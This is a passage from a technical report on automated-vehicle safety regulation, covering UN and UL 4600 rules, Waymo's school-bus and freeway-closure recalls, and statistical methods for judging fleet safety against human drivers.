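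The Alliance's objection about confidentiality is stronger. Safety cases, audit records, occurrence reports and recorder data form a detailed account of what a company knew and when. Lawyers in an American civil case can demand these documents, and the UN text says that an ADS "shall not cause" a collision. The Alliance fears that candid internal analyses will become admissions in court, and it wants protection against this. A company that expects its doubts to be read out to a jury has a reason not to write them down, and the safety case would then lack information it needs. But a protection broad enough to cover the facts of a crash would remove one of the few checks that do not depend on the maker's goodwill, and it would be hard to defend after Cruise. A narrower rule could protect the analysis and leave the recorded data open to disclosure.

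Consumer Reports, by contrast, wants more reporting. It wants every crash report to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it tried to reach a minimal risk condition and whether a remote assistant was involved. It also wants companies to report how many miles they drive with the ADS engaged, since crash counts mean little without them. NHTSA describes its order as an early warning built on individual crashes, not as a basis for normalised comparisons. The settlement with Cruise, which followed a scandal, did require the company to report its mileage, fleet size and important software updates.

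The two sides also disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and calls for independent evaluation. The Alliance notes that the draft did not say whether the required independent reviewer must come from outside the company, and it wants suitably separated employees to qualify. It adds that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the text would require. If that is right, it is a reason not to make companies wait for a review that nobody can carry out, but also a reason to doubt how much a European or Japanese approval will prove in the first few years.

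Makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and federal standards have to be objective and testable. A requirement to write a convincing safety argument does not meet those criteria. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead require safety cases through a separate documentation rule and audit them afterwards. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may still shape what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

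### What the first version of the UN rules lacks

In October 2026, before Regulation 185 had taken effect, the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and reporting. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Commission wants objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, which supports the industry's complaint that the present criteria are vague. It also wants common audit rules, so that one country's certificate is valid in another, and confidentiality rules for sharing field data. The amendments would also divide responsibilities between the company that designs an ADS and the company that operates it, which matters whenever a robotaxi service buys its driving system from another company.

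The Commission proposes adding leading safety performance indicators, of the kind it had tested on data from human drivers. If the rules also set limits for these indicators, a maker whose fleet lost track of pedestrians more often than the limit allowed would have to report it to the authority, even if no vehicle had hit anyone.

The Commission also wants explicit links from a finding to corrective action, and from there to a review of the approval. Regulation 185 grants approval based on a safety case. If field data refutes a claim in that safety case, the argument for approval no longer holds, and the proposal suggests that the adopted text is not clear enough about what should happen next. An authority can probably act under its general powers, but with an explicit trigger it would not have to decide, under pressure from a company with thousands of cars on the road, whether a finding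 is serious enough to justify a review.

A further proposal, supported by San Francisco's experience, would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UK has said that requirements may also be needed for how an ADS behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. It also sees risks in letting suppliers obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but it could leave legal responsibility unclear and allow one company to withhold information from the other.

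GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group has until January 2028 to present drafts and until January 2029 to present final proposals, with at least two rounds of amendments. In the meantime, a separate workshop on putting the rules into practice, which first met on 15 October 2026, can pass on what authorities learn. Judging by the UK's list, they will learn a good deal from the first few reports.

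In the United States, NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments due by 31 July 2027. It may publish chapters on subjects including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and continuous monitoring. The agency also plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation. If both projects go ahead as described, American companies will have a federal duty to report crashes and known defects, but the federal guidance on how to look for the problems that precede them will be voluntary.

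## From a field finding to a verified correction

To make a fleet safer after a problem has been found and reported, the maker still has to establish the cause, decide whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime, make and test a change, install it in every car and check on the road that the problem has gone. Waymo went through most of these steps in autumn 2025, after its robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses, and said that every car had the new software by 17 November. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

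### What UL 4600 and UN Regulation 156 require

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for software updates in countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The EU has applied it to new types since July 2022. An authority must audit the maker's software update management system, which covers how updates are planned, documented and delivered. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The regulation's definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so new weights for a neural network count as an update.

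| Step | UL 4600 | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The maker collects violations of its SPIs and links them to software versions | No duty to look for problems, but the maker's records show which software each vehicle type should have |
| Root cause | The maker improves the product from SPI data, which it can hardly do without knowing the cause | No requirement |
| Limits on operation | The safety case has to stay valid, so a refuted claim calls for a limit or a quick correction | No requirement, unless the limit itself arrives as a software update |
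| Change and regression tests | The maker reduces the risks of updating and analyses how the update affects safety | The maker assesses which approved or safety-relevant systems the update affects, and confirms that it has verified and validated the update |
| Safety case | The maker corrects the argument and reviews the SPIs | The maker returns to the approval authority if the update affects an approved system |
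| Staged release | The duty to reduce the risks of updating applies here too | The maker identifies the target vehicles, confirms compatibility, guards against tampering and provides for failed installations |
| Check in the field | SPIs go on testing the corrected claim | No requirement |

The UN regulation mostly covers how updates are delivered, so an update that installs correctly on the right cars can comply fully without fixing the original problem. UL 4600 comes closer to requiring a correction that works, but it sets no deadline. Ratiu and colleagues propose basing the deadline on both the increase in risk and the size of the fleet.

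Waymo does not have to follow either text in the United States, where UL 4600 is voluntary and Regulation 156 does not apply. The legal instrument there is the recall, in which the manufacturer reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA.

### Triage and root cause

On an undivided road, American drivers in both directions generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the arm had gone back in. Waymo detected this through its field monitoring, according to the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

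A news report described an encounter on the same date, which may have been the same one. A Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then steered round the front of a school bus and along its whole left side while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

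Triage means deciding which findings to pursue first, based on how much harm each could do and how often it happens. The first signal may be an SPI violation, a complaint or a police citation. Analysts can easily give low priority to a single car that creeps past a bus without touching anyone, particularly if they judge events by their outcome. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated because more of the company's cars were passing buses with the stop arm out, and they found a common cause.

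The system had long included a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do but left the priority feature unchanged. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

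An analyst who had stopped at "the car passed a bus" might have collected more pictures of stop arms, which would not have helped because these cars had already been yielding. Tracing the fault to the August release explained why it began when it did. A full analysis would also explain why testing missed it. One possible reason is that schools are closed for most of the summer, so road tests in the weeks before an August release would include few school buses.

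On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. Waymo sent it to the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The release also contained other changes to how cars behave around school buses. Bundling changes is efficient, but it makes it harder to tell which of them had an effect.

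### Why retraining is harder to contain than a code fix

Some corrections affect only specified places. One example is Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads, which, according to NHTSA, consisted of tighter weather limits and a map update. A code change can have wider effects, but engineers can trace which parts of the program use the changed function and test those. Retraining a neural network adjusts all its weights, and the same weights contribute to many different outputs.

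Suppose a detector gives image *a*, a road worker in a yellow jacket, too low a score for "person". Training raises the score by shifting each weight slightly in the direction that helps. To a first approximation, one such step changes the score of any other image *b* by

Δf(b) ≈ η · e · ∇f(a)·∇f(b),

where f is the score, e is how far the score of *a* fell short, η is the size of the step, and ∇f lists how strongly an image's score depends on each weight. If both images depend on the same weights in the same way, the product at the end is large and positive, and the score of *b* rises too. That is welcome if *b* shows another road worker. If *b* shows a yellow jacket hanging on a fence, the car may now brake for nobody. If the product is negative, the score of *b* falls, and a pedestrian whom the old model detected may vanish.

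So the property that lets a network generalise from a correction can also cause errors on other images. Engineers can calculate the effect of a single training step on any image they have, but not on images they lack, and retraining takes a great many steps. They can reduce the risk by mixing the old data with the new, freezing most of the weights, or leaving the network alone and adding a separate rule. A rule such as "do not move while the stop arm is out" is easy to inspect, but it still depends on a network to detect the arm.

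Waymo's August release is a real example of a change causing trouble elsewhere in the system. A new prediction method led to a problem in an older feature that used its output. Waymo does not specify in its account whether the new method was learned, but developers commonly train networks for this task. Either way, a team that tested the new predictor by itself could have found it more accurate than the old one and missed the problem.

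### Regression tests, the safety case and staged release

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, usually by running the new software on a library of recorded scenes. The results need to be compared scene by scene, because a better average can hide new failures, as with the pedestrian detector. If the old model fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 90, the new model may have fixed 50 of those failures and added 40 new ones. Somebody should review those 40 individually, since a new failure near a school bus may matter more than several fixed failures in empty car parks.

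Recordings also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the corrected car. In a recording of the school-bus fault, the car drives past the bus. The corrected car stays where it is, so from that moment a simulator has to supply the reactions of the bus and the traffic behind. The result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of how drivers behave when they are kept waiting.

The maker then has to repair the safety case, including any evidence that it gathered with the old software. How much the old mileage still counts is a question for the release decision. The new claim and its SPI should cover every reason the car might not stay stopped for a school bus, since any of them could endanger a child crossing the street. A claim that Waymo's cars no longer drive past a school bus to clear the road for it would have been true but too narrow.

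In countries that apply Regulation 156, the maker has to involve the approval authority if an update affects an approved system, which can slow the correction down. With an ADS, almost any meaningful change to driving behaviour could affect the approved system. If the authority took a month to extend the approval each time, the faulty version would stay on the road for that month unless the maker restricted its operation.

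A staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets the update first, protects against frequent faults but does little against rare ones. If 5 per cent of a fleet of 3,000 cars gets the update for a week, and each car drives 150 miles a day, those 150 cars cover 157,500 miles. If the update has introduced a fault that shows up once in 100,000 miles, the expected number of events that week is 1.6, and there is a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If all 3,000 cars had received the update at once, the expected number would have been 31.5. For a new fault that shows up once in a million miles, the chance of seeing it in the first week of the staged release is only about 15 per cent.

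A gradual rollout also leaves the old fault in the rest of the fleet for longer. Waymo's rollout took 12 days, and if it proceeded evenly, the average car received the correction six days after the rollout began. A fast rollout makes more sense for a small change to a rule than for a retrained network.

Another option is to return to the previous version, which is the natural choice when a release introduced the fault. Regulation 156 requires that the vehicle be able to restore the earlier software or reach a safe state if an installation fails, but it does not require this when an update installs correctly and then makes the vehicle drive badly. Going back also undoes whatever the release corrected, which may be why Waymo wrote a hotfix, although Waymo gives no reason in its report.

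### School buses after the fix

The last step is to check on the road that the correction worked. Waymo knew of 12 citations that it attributed to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, or between one and two a week. If the fix had changed nothing, two normal school weeks without a citation would have had a probability of about 4 per cent, so they would have been fairly good evidence of some improvement. The first two weeks after the fix did not provide that evidence, because they were not free of citations and one of them was Thanksgiving week, when many school buses do not run.

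The school district in Austin, Texas, uses cameras on its buses to record vehicles that pass illegally. By late November 2025, it had documented 19 incidents with Waymo cars. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited the district's letter in an email to Waymo and asked whether the company had developed a fix, would file a recall and had stopped driving at the times the district had asked it to. Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a reposted news story, dates the email to 24 November. It also reports that at least five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo said it had issued an update, and that the district alleged another on 1 December.

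On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including data on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company announced it three days later. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes the company as saying the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". The recall covered 3,067 driving systems but took no cars off the road, because all of them already had the new software.

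Austin's count kept rising, from 20 in early January (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026) to 23 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six.

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause from the fault that had led to Waymo's recall. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin at about 7.55 am on 12 January. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had strobing red lights and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant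 in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. There was no crash.

Even a perfect correction of the August fault would not have prevented this. The car's software had to stop concluding that the car was in the way. It also had to recognise the signals without help, or not automatically accept a "No" when the car's own cameras showed flashing red lights. Waymo's figure of 12 counts citations by cause, while Austin's figures count incidents by what the car did. A maker that closes a finding by cause may have removed that cause and still have cars passing school buses.

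NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025.

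That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The fault had been widespread for about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted almost a year, including roughly 33 school weeks. Even if incidents per school week had fallen by three quarters, slightly more would have come after the fix than before it. But the remedy was supposed to eliminate the defect, not just make it rarer, and nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out the actual rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

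The public counts do not settle the question either. Austin documented 19 incidents by late November and only four more in the next two months, so NHTSA's finding of a majority probably depends largely on incidents outside those figures. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, places all 19 after the update. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 12 citations before 15 November, since Atlanta accounted for at most six of them.

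Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If correct, this is encouraging, because the period includes several months of school as well as the summer holidays. But a citation requires someone to record the incident and the police to act on it, and the first event on Waymo's list did not lead to one. NHTSA's majority and Waymo's lack of citations since March could both be accurate if most of the later incidents happened in the winter.

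Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed its remedy, and a remote assistant's wrong answer led to at least one of these incidents. None of the sources reports that a car hit a child while passing a bus. NHTSA has yet to determine in its query how many incidents there were, whether the August fault recurred, how many of the other incidents involved remote assistants, and whether Waymo's later changes have solved the problem. It could close the query without further action or press for a new or wider recall.

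### Restricting operation while engineers prepare a remedy

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. The districts' request would have interrupted the service for hours every school day. Since districts know where and when their buses stop, a route planner could instead have avoided only those streets, for a few minutes at a time. The fix turned out to be incomplete, and either measure would have limited the consequences.

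Waymo was more willing to restrict its cars after they drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The table follows the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and takes its autumn figures from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Incidents in 2026 | Restriction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: six cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned road works | Waymo limits freeway driving | Operational measures to make the cars more aware of freeway closures and respond better to them |
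| 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo limits freeway driving from 19 May until it has found and addressed the causes | New software from 16 June, better handling of planned closures and more remote assistance |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight closed-lane incidents, then three more on 9 November | California bars Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stops freeway driving elsewhere | No final remedy by 30 November |

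In May, the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or treated some other hazard on the freeway as more important. On 8 June, Waymo decided on a recall that eventually covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA recorded in its acknowledgement that Waymo was still developing the remedy and had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

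The engineers had 37 days, from 19 May to 25 June, to find the cause, write a remedy and test it while the restriction protected road workers from the fault. In the school bus case, the fleet kept driving for the 38 days between the first known event and the decision to send out a hotfix. Freeways are much easier to avoid than school buses, however, because a robotaxi can usually take a longer route.

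Each restriction protected people only while it lasted. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo lifted its limits once it had better measures for closures, and within a month its cars were driving between cones in California. After the second restriction, the fleet returned to freeways nine days after the first cars received the new software. The cars then entered closed lanes at least 11 times in 40 days that autumn, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. When incidents occur weeks apart, nine days is too short to tell whether they have stopped. Waymo would have needed other evidence, such as test-track trials with different arrangements of cones and signs, before concluding that the cars could handle closures.

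Several cars also made the same mistake on the same day. Judging by KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the three cars on 9 November all entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. If the first incursion had automatically closed that stretch to the rest of the fleet, as Koopman and Widen suggested for streets where a robotaxi is stuck, the later cars could have stayed out. A quick local restriction like this doesn't require knowing the root cause.

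KQED reports that California's ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. In the school bus case, by contrast, the cars keep driving while NHTSA investigates whether the remedy worked. The November recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. On the same day, Waymo filed another recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. It had again installed the fix before filing.

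The public knows the dates, causes and remedies described here largely because Waymo had to file recall reports. According to Wilson, Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not suit software that a company improves continuously. The paperwork is odd when the maker owns every car and has already updated it, but a company that improved its software every few weeks without filing reports would leave no comparable record of what it had tried to fix.

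### Fleet size and delay

The harm that a fault does before its correction grows with the number of cars and with the delay. Suppose N cars each drive m miles a day, a fault shows up λ times per mile, and the maker needs to see k events before it recognises a pattern. If it then takes D days to correct every car, the expected number of events is

k + N · m · λ · D.

The first term does not depend on fleet size, because a larger fleet collects its k events sooner, but the second term grows in proportion to fleet size. In the example below, the fault occurs once per million miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, the maker recognises the pattern at the fifth event, and the correction takes another 30 days.

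| | 3,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 0.45 | 3 |
| Average time until the fifth event | 11 days | Under 2 days |
| Further events during the 30 days | 13.5 | 90 |
| Total | 18.5 | 95 |
| Total if a restriction prevents 90 per cent of events after the first day | 6.8 | 16.7 |

Without a restriction, the larger fleet would have to complete the correction in four and a half days to keep its total at 18.5 events. That may be enough time to change a rule, but it is hardly enough for retraining, regression tests and a staged release. With a restriction from the second day, the larger fleet has fewer events in total than the smaller fleet has without a restriction.

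Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles, at the rate NHTSA gave, in the 56 days between the first known event with a school bus and the last car's update. Waymo decided to send out a hotfix after 38 days, the first cars received it six days later, and the rollout took another 12 days. Faster installation would therefore have saved little time compared with faster recognition and diagnosis. On the same timetable, Waymo could have expected about 60 citations instead of 12 with a fleet five times as large. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its present fleet.

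A hurried update may introduce a new fault. In the smaller fleet, an extra week of testing allows about three more events of the known kind. If the week removes a 10 per cent chance of releasing a new fault that would cause 50 events, it prevents five events on average and is worth taking. If it removes only a 2 per cent chance, it prevents one on average, and the maker should release the update. In practice these probabilities are guesses, and an engineer has less basis for guessing after retraining a network than after changing a single rule. While a restriction is in force, the maker can take the extra week in either case, because the delay then costs it mainly revenue.

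## Deciding to release and keep operating when the risk is uncertain

A maker can restrict its cars while it works on a known fault, but it can't do this for faults nobody has found. Some of those will remain at release, so the public bears a risk of uncertain size. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on what the maker can prove from mileage and partly on what "safe enough" should mean.

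### How many miles without a death

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is exp(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Driving n miles without a death therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any death rate above about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than human drivers' 1.26 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 240 million miles without a death.

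*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) brought this calculation into the debate about driverless cars. It used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a required mileage of 275 million miles. The required mileage rises as the death rate falls, and the rate fell from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

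Kalra and Paddock expected the test fleets of the time to need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, now covers 240 million miles in about 18 months. But it drives those miles with passengers on board, after the release decision they were supposed to inform.

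Even a fleet with half the human death rate will often fail the test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need to drive about 376 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The assumption of independence can also be wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. The assessor eventually becomes less confident in the car even if it never fails, because a long run without failures could also mean that failures come in clusters and the fleet has not yet met one.

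### Whether old miles count after an update

A fleet that takes 18 months to collect its evidence will have changed its software many times in that period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out the strict view that only miles driven by the same version count. Reusing older data is probably infeasible for learned components, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to justify it. Under the strict view, the count returns to zero with every release, so a fleet that updates every few weeks can never collect enough miles to show anything about deaths.

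Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but the safety of the next release is a separate question. Waymo says it answers that question through its internal safety framework and safety case.

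Bayesian methods allow something in between, giving old miles as much weight as the assessor can justify. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution over possible death rates. When the data contain few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on which distribution the analyst chose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers. They then use the distribution that fits this belief but is least favourable to the claim. It puts the remaining 10 per cent on a death rate barely above the human one, which is the hardest kind of bad rate to detect.

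After n miles without a death, the confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is then no lower than

0.9·exp(−εn) / [0.9·exp(−εn) + 0.1·exp(−pn)],

where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. With the 2013 rate, this reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the design needs 476 million miles, so the method does not always make things easier for the maker.

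For an update, the assessor also adds a belief about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The table assumes that the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, and its times are for the fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death | Time to drive them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | None | None |
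| 99% | About 19 million | Six weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | Just over a year |

The least favourable case is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. Miles driven by the old version, however many, are not evidence against this case. At 80 per cent, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old design. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this looks paradoxical and that someone might ask why not assess the new version from scratch.

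The result therefore depends mainly on the starting figure, which somebody has to supply. A maker could base it on its own history. If 2 of its last 50 releases had made the cars more dangerous, 96 per cent would be fair, and the same formula gives 61 million further miles, or four and a half months. Few makers would wait that long between updates. But a tested update can still make the cars worse in some way, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

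A single death also greatly increases the mileage a confident assessor needs. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with the 90 per cent belief needs about 186 million miles with no deaths, or 3.9 billion with one. The increase is so large because, in the least favourable distribution, a good design almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence for the bad alternative. A company that relies on its excellent engineering to shorten the test therefore can't treat the first death as bad luck.

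The same mathematics applies when the environment changes but the software does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer. Adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones, so they assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A maker moving from Phoenix to a snowy city could not use this argument, because it would have no grounds for believing the new conditions were no worse.

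### The newest crash comparisons

Human drivers have dozens of crashes that injure somebody for every fatal one, so a fleet produces enough data to estimate its injury risk much sooner than its fatality risk. Waymo publishes and regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*. The insurer Swiss Re carried out another study with Waymo using liability claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

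| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026, in five urban areas | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted by where the cars drive | Crashes with serious injury or death 95% lower, all injury crashes 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Crashes worth reporting to the police 68% lower, injury crashes 81% lower |
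| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against all local drivers | Property claims 88% lower, injury claims 92% lower |
| Insurance claims, newer cars | The same 25.3 million | Claims against drivers of recent models | Property claims 86% lower, injury claims 90% lower |

The first row is based on about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if the fleet had been lucky and its true average over this distance were nine such crashes, its rate would still be about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

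The human benchmark is less certain. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, measured against a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27 for the same kind of crash. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, and make no such allowance. Waymo's present rate of 0.67 is only 47 per cent below the lower benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people would not normally report, but it shows how much the estimated reduction depends on the benchmark. For crashes of all severities in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent.

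Another part of the difference arises because about half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody on board who could be hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in its own vehicles are 95 per cent rarer than the benchmark. Empty cars therefore can't explain the reduction in crashes, though they may exaggerate the reduction in injuries.

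Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which requires no mileage data and so can include every American operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also smaller. The mix doesn't show whether an operator's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to work that out.

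Jang used a language model to classify the crash reports and found that its classifications tended to reflect the operators' point of view. The recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model, using the operators' written descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way. Studies that rely on those descriptions, as Teoh and colleagues' does in part, may have some of the same bias.

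### What the comparisons can and cannot settle

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have had, over its history and on ordinary streets in its five urban areas. The evidence on serious injuries is newer and comes from Waymo itself, but the estimated reduction is very large. Pedestrians also appear to have benefited. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against about 93 expected. Teoh and colleagues could not confirm this from their smaller sample, which contained one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists.

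It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. That rate implies 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in their sample is little evidence of a lower rate. Over 271 million miles, it implies about six. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, so at most three were fatal, apart from any for which it could not obtain a police report. None or one fatal crash would be good evidence of a lower death rate, but three could plausibly be chance, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of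 the time.

No comparison yet covers freeways or snow, and none is much use for judging a single software version. In six weeks, the fleet of 3,000 drives about 19 million miles and should have about 13 injury crashes at Waymo's present rate. If an update doubled the rate, the fleet would have about 25. The maker should notice the increase if it compares the new version with the old. Anyone who compared the new version only with human drivers would still find 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

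### Positive risk balance and the cost of delay

The most common argument for release is positive risk balance, the principle that an automated car may go on the road if it causes less harm than human drivers would. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) traces the term to a German government ethics commission of 2017. Harm here usually means deaths, though it can include injuries and damage. BMW adopted positive risk balance as the goal for its traffic-jam system, and Koopman and Widen describe it as the main criterion in Waymo's and Cruise's safety messages.

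Comparing driverless cars with human drivers has a major advantage, because it counts the harm done by waiting. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for a much safer one. In the model, earlier release prevented more harm.

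The harm from a delay depends on its scale. If the 3,000 cars have half the human death rate, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about one extra death. If cars that safe were ready to take over 1 per cent of American driving, a year's delay would lead to about 180. A ban that set the whole industry back would lead to many deaths, while a few weeks without freeway driving would do very little harm. The argument against delay is much weaker when applied to narrow restrictions than to keeping a safer technology out of use.

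It also assumes that the technology is in fact safer. Koopman and Wagner point out that the RAND study treated the cars' safety at release as perfectly known. Before release, a maker has only predictions from tests, simulations and analysis. If those predictions are wrong, early release can increase deaths.

The choice of human benchmark is also open to dispute, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive, but add that a crash rate below this average does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo uses a safety case, not this comparison, to decide when a release is safe enough, and later checks the safety case against the crash record.

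### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner point out that only large-scale operation can show how safe self-driving cars are, but a maker can't justify large-scale operation without knowing how safe they are. In their example, a developer completes 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 million miles of road tests without an incident. Even then, the cars could be less safe than these results suggest if there is a heavy tail of events too rare to appear in the recordings.

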